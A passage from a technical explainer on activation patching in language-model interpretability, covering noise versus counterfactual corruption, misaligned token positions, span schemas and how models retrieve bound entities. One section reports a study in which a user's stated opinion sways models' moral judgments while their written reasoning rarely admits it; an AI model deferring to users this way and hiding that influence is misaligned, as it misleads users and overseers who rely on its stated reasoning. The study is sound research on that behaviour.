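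This is better evidence against noise than the split attention in the indirect object task, because common words also remove the information but leave the model with real tokens. However, a string such as "of the and" is also unusual, as are nine of these words in a row. The experiment shows that real word embeddings disrupt the model less than noise does, though they may still disrupt it.

### When noise is the practical choice

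The strongest reason to use noise is that it doesn't require a matched prompt. Meng and colleagues could trace 1,000 facts with noise, while Zhang and Nanda found 145 equal-length pairs among the same kinds of facts. Noise also leaves the text unchanged, so every position in the corrupted run corresponds to the same position in the clean run. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever possible, but accept noise if the tokens don't align or no analogous word exists.

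Noise may also suit a researcher who wants to know where a model processes anything about a subject. Adding noise to "Angela Merkel" hides that she is a politician, so components that recognise political leaders can show an effect, which they can't when the name is swapped for "Joe Biden". However, the result doesn't show which property of the subject a component handles.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit that can generate the corrupted prompt automatically, for example by replacing a word with another of the same part of speech and checking that the new word is also a single token. It warns the user if the two prompts have the same answer, which makes the pair unsuitable. Some researchers now avoid noise altogether. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of models that predict mathematical formulas, cites the off-distribution problem and uses averages or activations from related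 tokens instead.

Others still follow Meng and colleagues' recipe, especially when they apply tracing to a new kind of model. Lu and colleagues used it to test whether restoring a whole mixture-of-experts layer points to a single expert. They drew only one noise sample per prompt and kept only prompts on which the noise lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5. This ensures that there is something to restore, but it limits the results to facts on which the noise had this effect. As the competing answer, they used the false answer that the dataset supplies for each fact, such as "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33.

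In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) used noise of three standard deviations on models that fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. These models attend in both directions, so noise on the subject can also change activations at earlier positions, which is impossible in GPT-2. But the effects again peaked in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token.

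The diffusion models LLaDA and Dream had lower peaks than comparable next-token models. Among facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence, LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as Llama 3's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen2.5's. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread factual recall more widely. But noise may instead affect the two kinds of model differently, and comparing peak heights alone can't rule that out.

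Park and Jo also best answer the off-distribution objection, because they checked the site with two methods that don't use noise. One uses gradients from a clean run to estimate how much each MLP output contributes to the answer. The other sets the MLP outputs in a window of ten layers to zero and measures how much the answer's probability falls. They ranked the layers by each method and compared the rankings with those from noise.

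| Model | Correlation with gradients | Correlation with zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Dream | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Zeroing an output is unnatural too, but the gradient method doesn't change the run, so the agreement makes it unlikely that noise created the site in these two models. The agreement is weaker evidence for the height of the peak, because a ranking ignores how large the effects are. The objection is therefore stronger against a claim such as "this layer restores half of the fact" than against a claim about which layers matter most.

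### Noise in images

Researchers who patch models that take images as input face the same choice, with more ways to corrupt the input. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise of three standard deviations to all the visual tokens, which reduces accuracy to chance. *V-SEAM* (2025) instead edits a chosen object, attribute or relation, and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) pairs bar charts that each have their own correct answer. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), the middle MLP layers appeared more important with pairs of meaningful images, and the later ones appeared more important with noise. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) compared blur with the kind of noise that image generators learn to remove. Under both, the image patches with the largest effects mostly lay outside the object in question, but the size of the effects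 was less stable. Switching from noise to blur raised the average largest effect from 0.54 to 0.80 in one model and lowered it from 0.95 to 0.64 in another.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows most clearly that noise and a counterfactual can test different things. The experiment restores the clean activations at the text tokens to test whether they carry information from the original image. If the corrupted input is another meaningful image, these activations can fail to override it because that image supports a different answer. If the corrupted input is pure noise, it supports no competing answer, and the model answered correctly in at least 81.9% of cases on every task. The text tokens can therefore hold enough information to answer the question even when the model gives more weight to the image.

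## Pairs whose tokens do not line up

Common words are usually single tokens, but many names are not, so swapping in a different subject often changes the length of the prompt. Adding noise to the original subject does not. The change in length is a problem for a sweep, because the code that copies an activation "at position 7" uses the same index in both runs, which makes sense only if the seventh token has the same role in both prompts.

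### One extra token

In the following schematic pair, every word counts as one token. The answer is "French" for the clean prompt and "Italian" for the corrupted prompt.

| Position | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | Anna |
| 2 | lives | Maria |
| 3 | in | lives |
| 4 | Paris | in |
| 5 | and | Rome |
| 6 | usually | and |
| 7 | speaks | usually |
| 8 | | speaks |

The extra name "Maria" shifts every later token in the corrupted prompt by one position, so a patch at position 7 copies the clean state of "speaks" onto "usually". After the last layer, that state contains the finished prediction "French", but the model's answer comes from position 8, and no later attention head can move the prediction there, so recovery is 0. Copying the same state onto the corrupted "speaks" at position 8 would give a recovery of 1, but the sweep can't test that position because the clean prompt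 has no token there.

The extra token also misaligns the city. Patching the embedding at position 4 turns the corrupted prompt into "Anna Maria lives Paris Rome and usually speaks", which names two cities. Patching at position 5 replaces "Rome" with "and", which leaves no city. The logit of "Italian" probably falls, and this counts as partial recovery under the formula, although the embedding of "and" contains nothing about Paris. On a map labelled with the clean words, "and" would seem to carry the city and the last token would seem not to matter. If only some pairs in a dataset have an extra token, averaging over them spreads a sharp peak across neighbouring positions.

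Copying by content instead, from "Paris" at position 4 to "Rome" at position 5, matches the words but may carry over the wrong position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, so the copied "Paris" would still be marked as token 4, like the "in" before it, and nothing would be marked as token 5. A head that attends to the previous token could then miss it. Llama models encode position inside each attention head, so a copied residual stream takes on its new position there, but it still contains whatever earlier layers computed from the old one. For example, if an activation stores another token's location as a distance, that distance stays correct only if the extra token doesn't fall between the two.

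Misaligned tokens cause even more trouble when patching attention weights. In the clean run, a head at "speaks" has seven weights, one for each token it can read. In the corrupted run, it has eight. If the head puts most of its weight on "Paris" in the clean run, copying those weights by index into the corrupted run makes it read "in" instead. Copying the head's output avoids this particular error because the output already contains what the head read.

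### Before the first change

The shift affects every position except the first. "Anna" comes before any difference between the prompts, so patching it has no effect by construction, however much the model relies on it.

This can rule out most of a prompt as a place to patch. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of real moral disputes and asked whether the person who wrote each one was in the wrong. One version of the prompt adds a sentence after the description: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The model needs the description to judge the dispute, but every activation there is identical with and without the suggestion, so a sweep over those tokens would return only zeros.

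If the suggestion came before the description, the description's tokens could show an effect, but the experiment would change because the model would process the dispute with the user's opinion already in context.

After an inserted token, even words that both prompts share can have different activations. The activations at "lives" differ between the schematic prompts because the word has moved and because heads there can attend to "Maria". An insertion therefore also removes some of the control that a minimal pair provides, since patches at unchanged words can have effects that come from the shift or the extra word rather than from the city.

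### Equal length, different words

Zhang and Nanda avoided the shift in their factual-recall pairs by requiring both prompts to have the same number of tokens. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" are both 11 tokens long under GPT-2's tokenizer. Because they also share the ending "is in the city of", each word of that ending has the same position in both prompts, and a patch at "city" or the final "of" copies between tokens with the same role.

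Equal length does not guarantee that the tokens inside the two subjects play matching roles. "Tower" and "Temple" line up and both complete a name, but "The" lines up with the first piece of "Kinkakuji". Copying the embedding of "The" into that position removes the start of the temple's name without supplying any part of "Eiffel". Patching in the other direction puts a piece of "Kinkakuji" in front of an intact "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda used each pair in both directions, so their average for the earlier subject tokens combines both kinds of patch, which makes the comparison between the last subject token and the middle ones less exact.

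The same problem can arise within a word. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models infer what a drug does from the ending of its name. They compared real names such as "ampicillin" with invented ones such as "dimicillin", replacing the stem with one of the same length. If a tokenizer splits one name just before "-cillin" and the other a letter later, both can have the same number of tokens, but their last tokens will contain different amounts of the ending.

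### Filtering and single-token words

The simplest remedy is to discard pairs of unequal length. *CircuitKIT* enforces equal length when it fills a template, because its circuit-finding methods subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, position by position.

Discarding pairs with unequal token counts may leave a set that doesn't represent the task. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from damaged inputs, had to leave dropout and distractors out of its patching experiments because both change the number of tokens. It kept replaced and misspelled words, but excluded any example whose clean and corrupted versions differ in length. This length filter probably affects misspellings most. A misspelled word often splits into more tokens than the original, so the filter favours words that were already split into several tokens and misspellings that don't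 add another. The model may recover from these more or less easily than from typical misspellings.

Filtering can also leave pairs that match less closely in meaning. In another of Zhang and Nanda's pairs, the model has to name the continent of the Schreckhorn in one prompt and of Afghanistan in the other. The prompts are the same length, but one subject is a mountain and the other a country, so patching between them may also find components that distinguish mountains from countries.

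Using only single-token words, as in the earlier examples with first names, years and operands, also solves the problem inside the slot. But it limits the experiment to common words, and the limit depends on the tokenizer. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) tests the greater-than prompts on Llama-3-8B, whose tokenizer splits a four-digit year into three digits and one digit. In Llama's training data, a two-digit token like the final "17" was presumably never followed by another one. The model produced whitespace instead of a number, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 100% for GPT-2 small, where the template's tokens line up.

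### Landmarks and counting from the end

A researcher who wants to keep names of different lengths can patch at a position that every prompt has, such as the last token of the subject. The code finds that position's index separately in each prompt and copies the activation from one prompt to the other, so "Colosseum" and "Louvre" need not have the same number of tokens. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates for the indirect object task differ in length and wording, but all contain the two names, the token after S1, the repeated name and the last token. Haklay and colleagues call this partial alignment.

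The sweep then covers only the landmarks. If the model recognises a name before its last token, as GPT-2 XL did with "Windows" in "Windows Media Player", patching only the last token may miss the decisive step.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) fills in the gaps between landmarks. Its prompts contain rewards and time horizons that take different numbers of tokens, but they all have the same headings, such as SITUATION, TASK and CONSTRAINT. The code finds the headings, option labels, amounts and times in both prompts and maps the tokens between them in proportion. If a segment runs from $a$ to $b$ in one prompt and from $a'$ to $b'$ in the other, ordinary linear interpolation sends position $p$ to

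$$p' = a' + \frac{p-a}{b-a}\,(b'-a')$$

rounded to a whole number. Suppose a segment covers positions 20 to 24 in one prompt and 20 to 26 in the other. Its middle token, 22, goes to 23, and its last goes to 26. But 21 maps to 21.5 and 23 to 24.5, so their targets depend on the rounding rule, and two of the seven positions receive nothing. The method keeps each activation in the right part of the prompt, which is enough to compare the CONSTRAINT field with the TASK field. It can't show which word within a field matters.

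Counting from the end works if the prompts differ in length only near the beginning. In the schematic pair, "speaks" is the last token in both prompts, and "Paris" and "Rome" are both fourth from last. If the extra word came after the city instead, the cities would line up only when counting from the start. With extra words in both places, neither method would align every token.

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) puts a learned prefix, a series of trained vectors, in front of questions about syllogisms to change the model's answers. A prefix of length $m$ moves every later token by $m$, so the code matches token $i$ of the ordinary prompt with position $i+m$ of the prefixed one. It doesn't patch the prefix itself, which has no counterpart in the ordinary prompt. The experiment copies activations from the ordinary run into the prefixed run after one layer and measures how much of the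 prefix's effect disappears. In 24 cases with Gemma, copying all the prompt tokens removed 79% of the effect, copying only the last token before the answer removed 1%, and copying only the syllogism removed almost none.

The large effect shows that patches can work across a shift. Testing only the two obvious landmarks would have shown almost no effect, so the instructions, the answer labels and the answer cue must contribute, either alone or together with the other tokens. The ordinary prompt has no dummy prefix, so the two runs differ in the positions of all their tokens as well as in what the prefix contains. A neutral prefix of length $m$ would remove the difference in position.

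### Grouping tokens into spans

Even if the two prompts in each pair line up, the pairs in a dataset may not line up with one another. Position 7 might hold a verb in one pair and a name in the next, so an average over position 7 would mean little. Many automatic methods for finding circuits therefore add up each component's effects over all positions.

Haklay and colleagues show two ways that summing effects across positions distorts the results. First, positive and negative effects can cancel. If a connection between two components has an effect of +10 at one position and −9 at another (invented numbers), the sum is 1, so an important connection looks negligible. Second, small effects can add up. A connection with an effect of 0.5 at each of 15 positions totals 7.5, which ranks it above one with an effect of 6 at a single position.

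They measured both problems on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by comparing rankings of the model's connections. Letting opposite effects cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Summing over positions instead of taking the largest effect changed 17.5%. Using the same method on different samples of prompts changed less than 4%.

Their solution is a schema, a list of roles used to divide every prompt into consecutive spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" is the subject, and in another prompt "Black Plague" can fill the same role, however many tokens it has. The method estimates the effect of patching each connection at each token, using gradients instead of a separate run for every patch. It then adds the effects within each span and averages the totals over the dataset. The resulting circuit can include a head at one role and leave it out at the others.

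Haklay and colleagues tested this on three tasks, with 500 prompts for finding each circuit and 500 for evaluating it:

| Task | Model | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small, Llama-3-8B | Three unrelated names |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Start year ending in 01 |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | Average activations over several versions of the prompts |

Winobias tests whether a model uses gender stereotypes to identify the profession a pronoun refers to. On every task, circuits that distinguish positions were much smaller than circuits that don't, but matched the full model's top prediction about as often. On the greater-than task, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections.

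The greater-than result supports keeping positions apart, but it doesn't test spans of different lengths. Unlike "Black Plague" in the example, every noun in the actual dataset is a single token, and all prompts line up exactly. The evidence for schemas comes from the indirect object and Winobias prompts, which do vary in length.

A schema also has to separate tokens that the model uses differently. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply schemas. Given only the greater-than prompts, it put all four digits of the start year in one span. Given also the tokens that most affected GPT-2's output, it separated the century from the last two digits, as a human-written schema did. Small circuits based on the first schema matched GPT-2 less well, as one would expect, since only the last two digits set the lower limit. With the extra information, the automatic schemas did about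 as well as the human ones.

Grouping has other drawbacks. Effects of opposite sign can still cancel within a span. All prompts must have the same spans in the same order, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyse "John and Mary … John" and "Mary and John … John" separately. A schema covering both would have to put the subject and the indirect object in one span, but the task depends on the difference between them. They also discarded prompts that Claude failed to divide correctly into the required spans. They accepted losses of up to 10%, but the share of prompts divided correctly varied between attempts. In one case, three runs of the same procedure gave 48%, 92% and 89%.

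A schema specifies how to combine effects after patching, but not which activation to copy when the two prompts in a pair differ in length. If "war" replaces a two-token subject, the researcher still has to choose a landmark or average the tokens.

### Reasoning written to a fixed length

These problems get worse when a model reasons in writing before it answers. *From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the activations of key reasoning tokens can flip a model's final answer, so the reasoning text is worth patching. But two prompts that differ by one word can lead to reasoning of different lengths, and so can two runs of the same prompt if the model samples its words at random.

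Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, control the length by writing their own problems and reasoning. A problem lists facts, such as "L is true", and numbered rules, such as "If L then N". Each reasoning step gives, in a fixed format, the facts it uses, the rule it applies and the new fact it derives. Every fact is a single capital letter, so a program can change one without changing the format.

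To study how the model chooses a rule, for instance, the program changes two rules:

| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 | If F then R | If L then N |
| Rule 3 | If L then N | If A then N |
| Rule to apply to L | 3 | 2 |

The model should derive N from L in both prompts, but by a different rule in each. The program checks that the two prompts have the same structure and discards any pair that doesn't match. It tries up to ten times as many problems as it needs. The reasoning has the same length in both versions, and during the experiment the code feeds the model this prepared text instead of letting it write its own. The rule number the model must predict is therefore at the same position in both runs.

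This alignment lets Nguyen and colleagues patch two places separately. Patching at the changed rules identifies the heads that read them, and patching at the token just before the rule number identifies the heads that make the choice. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 30 best heads for making the choice, about 3% of the total, together restored nearly all of the logit difference. The same proportion was enough in the other models and for choosing which fact to use, but it restored only about 60% to 85% of the difference for deciding whether to add another fact. The heads that read the rules and facts were in earlier layers and in most cases restored much less, perhaps because several heads read the same information.

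The length requirement is most restrictive when Nguyen and colleagues change the search strategy. They use worked examples in the prompt to show the possible deductions being explored in a different order, such as following one chain to its end before starting another. The two strategies must produce reasoning of the same length, which excludes problems that one of them solves in fewer steps. The experiment can find heads that follow the order of the steps, but not heads that matter only when one strategy takes longer. Changing the search strategy had weaker effects than the other changes, and those effects were less consistent across models.

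The format also limits how far the results extend. Nguyen and colleagues found similar effects when the reasoning was in English sentences, but those sentences kept the same sequence of steps. A model that writes its reasoning freely may skip, repeat or correct steps.

### The same response after different prompts

Im and colleagues' design lets the prompts differ in length but keeps the response fixed. They took a response the model had written to one of the prompts, with or without the suggestion that the author was in the wrong, and ran the model on that same text after each prompt. They could compare the model's probabilities for the next word at every token of the response. Patches match tokens by their place in the response, so the fortieth response token in one run corresponds to the fortieth in the other, even if their absolute positions differ. The final question, "Is the author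 in the wrong?", and its answer instructions can be matched too, because they come after the suggestion and have the same wording in both prompts.

The suggestion reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In 500 responses from each model, a keyword search followed by manual checks found 4 acknowledgements of the suggestion by Gemma and 113 by DeepSeek, so reading the reasoning would usually not reveal its influence.

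To decide where to patch, Im and colleagues trained a small network to edit activations in a middle layer so that the model's predictions would match those for the other prompt. This step compares only outputs, so the prompts don't have to line up. The most influential edits were often at the final question and at filler tokens, such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. The researchers then copied the model's own activations at these places from one run into the other. They measured recovery as the fraction by which the patch reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of predictions differ.

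| Tokens patched | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 11.4% | |
| Question and its instructions | | 11.3% |
| Both | 16.2% | 19.3% |

Patching the filler and question tokens recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the difference as patching the same number of random tokens. These tokens therefore carry an unusually large part of the suggestion's influence, which a search limited to meaningful words in the reasoning would have missed. However, more than 80% of the difference remained. One likely reason is that copying activations from the run without the suggestion into the run with it leaves the suggestion in the prompt, where later layers can still access it directly.

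The shift may also reduce recovery, since each copied activation comes from a run in which every token after the description has a different position. Because the control prompt omits the suggestion instead of replacing it with a neutral remark of equal length, the experiment can't separate the effects of the user's opinion, the extra sentence, and the change in position. A remark such as "I read this yesterday and am curious what you think", adjusted to the same number of tokens, would keep the positions the same and leave the opinion as the main difference.

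## Telling three retrieval mechanisms apart in lists of bound entities

Even when two prompts match token for token, it can be unclear which variable a patch has carried over. This problem arose in research on entity binding, which means keeping track of which things in a text belong together. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model should answer "Ann". Both names occur in the prompt, so the model has to use the pairing. Several studies concluded that models find the answer by its place in the list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) then tested longer lists with a different kind of counterfactual prompt and found that place is only one of three signals models use.

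### Evidence for position

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) mostly uses lists of two pairs, and sometimes three. A typical prompt for LLaMA-30B says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks where one of them lives. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at one country's token with those from a prompt about other people and countries. In an invented example, the other prompt begins with Carol and Peru. When Peru's activations replace France's, the model places Alice in Lima. Peru was paired with Carol in the other prompt, so the model can't be matching Alice to a country labelled with her name. Peru and France do share a position, as each came first in its list.

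They also measured the average difference between the activations of second and first countries. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's made the model swap the two answers, and accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Changing the position encodings to swap the two names' places in the text had almost no effect, so "position" in this research means order of mention, not a token's index.

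Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used lists of seven items, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ...". In Llama2-7B they found a direction in the activations along which order of mention increases. They moved the activation of the queried box along this direction in equal steps, without copying anything from a second prompt. In one example the answer changed from "coffee" to "stone", then "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". These answers follow the order of the list, except that the second "map" appears in place of "coat", the middle item.

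Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, also used seven boxes, and patched the outputs of attention heads in Llama-7B. Here is their test for position, shortened to three boxes:

| Prompt | Contents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | document in X, pot in Y, cross in Z | Box X | document |
| Counterfactual | book in A, cup in B, computer in C | Box C | computer |

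A head that carries the position of the computer should make the model answer "cross", the third object in the original list. In the two groups of heads that pass information towards the answer, 5 of 7 and 14 of 20 heads carried position by this test. But neither Box C nor the computer exists in the original prompt, so only position could have selected an answer. If a head also carried the label "C", it would have had nothing to match.

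Prakash and colleagues tested for labels separately, using a counterfactual prompt that lists Boxes A to C and then ends with a question about Box Y. That question has no right answer, so the heads may not have processed the label as they normally would.

The most convincing evidence came from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In simplified form, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the question is about Carla. In the counterfactual story, Carla comes first and pours tea. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the counterfactual run into the original run. At layers 34 to 52, the patch made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. Retrieval by position predicts this answer, because Carla's drink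 comes first in the counterfactual story and beer comes first in the original. If the patch had carried the name "Carla", the answer would have stayed "coffee". After layer 56, the patched model answered "tea", so by then the residual stream already held the retrieved answer.

This is good evidence that position dominates in a list of two, but every item in such a list is either first or last.

### Three ways to find an answer

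Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups, where a group is the set of entities in one clause. They copied the whole residual stream at the last token, as in the study of Bob and Carla. For each model, they chose the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. In gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters, the last token holds the information needed for retrieval at layers 16 to 18.

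Suppose the fourth group is "Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. The last token could hold three different things:

- Under the **positional mechanism**, it holds the number of the group, four. The model takes the food from the fourth group.
- Under the **lexical mechanism**, it holds the word from the question, "Tim". The model takes the food from whichever group contains that word.
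- Under the **reflexive mechanism**, it holds a pointer to the answer, "tea". The model looks for that word in the prompt and outputs it. If the word isn't there, the pointer leads nowhere.

The reflexive mechanism uses an indirect route to solve a problem with questions such as "Who loves tea?". The activations at "Tim" contain no information about the later word "tea", so the model can't find the name by searching for a name marked with "tea". But information about "Tim" can reach "tea", where the model can pick up a pointer that leads back to "Tim".

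### A pair with four different answers

Patching can tell these mechanisms apart only if they predict different answers, as in the earlier example with sums. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built the following pair:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

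Patching from the counterfactual run into the original one gives four different predictions.

| Mechanism | What the patch brings in | Match in the original list | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | group 2 | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |
| Patch has no effect | nothing | Tim loves tea | tea |

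The two lists contain the same eight words, so each signal has a match in the original. Because the pairings and the order differ, each signal leads to a different group.

This comparison needs at least four groups, because each of the three signals has to lead to a different group in the original list, and none may lead to the group that the original question asks about. A list of two can't separate the three signals from each other. The lists in Feng and Steinhardt and in the stories about Bob and Carla are too short for this comparison, whatever words they contain.

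Simpler changes to the list fail to tell the three mechanisms apart, even with four groups. In the table below, the original prompt stays the same and every counterfactual prompt asks about Ann. The last row shows Gur-Arieh and colleagues' pair, and the others are invented for comparison.

| Change | Counterfactual list | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea | ale | ale | ale |
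| Two groups trade places | Joe jam, Ann ale, Pete pie, Tim tea | jam | ale | ale |
| Two names trade places | Joe ale, Ann jam, Pete pie, Tim tea | jam | ale | jam |
| Two foods trade places | Ann pie, Joe jam, Pete ale, Tim tea | ale | ale | pie |
| Names and foods both move | Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam, Tim tea | jam | ale | pie |

Changing only the name in the question doesn't distinguish the three mechanisms, because they all predict "ale", though this kind of one-word swap worked well for verb agreement. Exchanging two foods leaves Ann in first place, so the positional and lexical mechanisms still predict the same answer.

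Gur-Arieh and colleagues also designed prompt pairs in which the positional signal pointed to the same answer as one of the other two signals, and the model consistently gave that answer. These results could easily mislead a researcher who was considering only the positional mechanism, because they would look like near-perfect confirmation of it.

Researchers can still test one signal at a time with short lists if they patch the items in the list instead of the last token. One example is the prompt "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q", with a question about the ball. Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the activations at "A" and "Q" with those at the same letters in a counterfactual prompt. If that prompt only reverses the order of the clauses, the new activation at "A" encodes second place but still links "A" to the pen, so the answer "A" indicates that the model used position. If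 the prompt swaps the ball and the pen instead, the activation at "A" still encodes first place but now links "A" to the ball, so the answer "A" indicates that the model used the lexical signal. In gemma-2-2b-it, both signals were present at these tokens in layers 12 to 19.

### What the longer lists showed

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism predicted the patched answers well when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of them when it pointed to the middle.

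The other signals compensated, and which one did so depended on the answer's position in its group. Most of the tasks had three entities per group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". When the answer was the first entity, the person, the reflexive signal contributed more than the lexical one. The lexical signal contributed more when the answer was the last entity, the instrument, and both contributed when it was the middle one. This fits the reason for having a reflexive mechanism, since the first entity can't carry information about the words that follow it. Feng and Steinhardt and the study of Bob and Carla had tested only questions about the last entity in a group, where the reflexive signal matters least.

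Many answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the group that the positional signal indicated, as though the model had located it only approximately. The 20% figure counts only exact matches, so it understates how much position matters. The skipped "coat" in Dai and colleagues' list may be a small example of the same imprecision, though they attribute it to their step size.

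Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, and two of the smaller ones on all ten. Within the Qwen family, position became more effective as the models grew, so the balance between the signals may differ in much larger models. The number of groups mattered more than the length of the text. Padding shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as a list of 20 changed the results only slightly.

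To describe how the signals combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of the answer in each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups in the original list that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. In the example with Ann and Tim, they are 2, 1 and 3. The lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of exactly one group. The positional signal is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The curve's width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. Pîslar and colleagues combined hypotheses by assigning each input to one of them, whereas here all three signals can contribute to the same answer.

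The fit used averages over 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices. The table shows how closely several versions of the formula matched gemma-2-2b-it's average probabilities on held-out combinations in the music task. The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Signals included | Answer first in group | Answer in middle | Answer last |
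|---|---|---|---|
| None (all groups equally likely) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Blurred position | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position, lexical, reflexive | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Blurred position, lexical | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position, reflexive | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Blurred position, lexical, reflexive | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the last row as 95% agreement. This figure measures the similarity between averaged distributions, not the share of individual answers the formula predicts, and treating all groups as equally likely already scores about 0.5. The improvement over exact position is still large, and the formula did almost as well on a second task and in a Qwen model, scoring 0.92 to 0.95.

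The older view wrongly treats position as exact and leaves out the lexical and reflexive signals. Blurring the position alone raises the view's average score from 0.44 to 0.76. Keeping the position exact and adding the other two signals instead raises it to 0.85. The earlier studies were right that position matters, but their lists were too short to show that it is imprecise and that other signals compensate for this.

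The pattern also held, with some changes, in text that looked less like a list. As filler between the groups increased, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, though the positional signal also became less precise. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

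### A pointer or the answer itself

Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out a weakness in the pair with Ann and Tim. The reflexive mechanism predicts "pie", which is also the right answer to the counterfactual prompt. If the model had already retrieved its answer by the patched layer, the patch would carry over that answer, and the output would also be "pie". In that case, the experiment would not show how the model finds an answer.

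To separate the two explanations, they changed the counterfactual prompt so that its answer doesn't occur in the original:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |
| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, cod | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

If the patched activation carries the answer itself, the model should output "cod", but if it carries a pointer to "cod", the model should not, because the original list doesn't contain that word. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched gemma-2-2b-it at the usual layer, the model did not give the counterfactual answer, which supports the pointer explanation.

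The patch might instead carry the finished answer while another part of the model suppresses foods that aren't in the prompt. But repeating the patch one layer later, after retrieval, did make the model output the absent word. Nothing in the model prevents such an answer, so the patch at the earlier layer can't have contained the finished answer.

A further test left the answer in the original prompt but stopped the last token from attending to it. Patching at the earlier layer then no longer produced the reflexive answer, but patching one layer later still did. This is the expected result if the model still has to follow the pointer at the earlier layer.

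No single pair of prompts could have settled the question. If the counterfactual answer also occurs in the original prompt, a pointer has a visible effect, but that effect looks the same as a finished answer's. If the answer is a new word, a finished answer is easy to recognise, but a pointer has no visible effect. The story about Carla used new drinks, so it could show clearly when "tea" had been retrieved but could not have detected a pointer to "tea".

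Using words in the counterfactual prompt that don't appear in the original also makes position look more important than it is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried counterfactual prompts that asked about a name missing from the original list, and others whose answer was missing from it. In both cases, the patched answers followed position alone, with a wide scatter. In the test with Boxes A to C and X to Z, both the name and the answer were missing from the original list, so the result would probably have pointed to position even if the heads also carried other signals.

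### Generating pairs from a causal model

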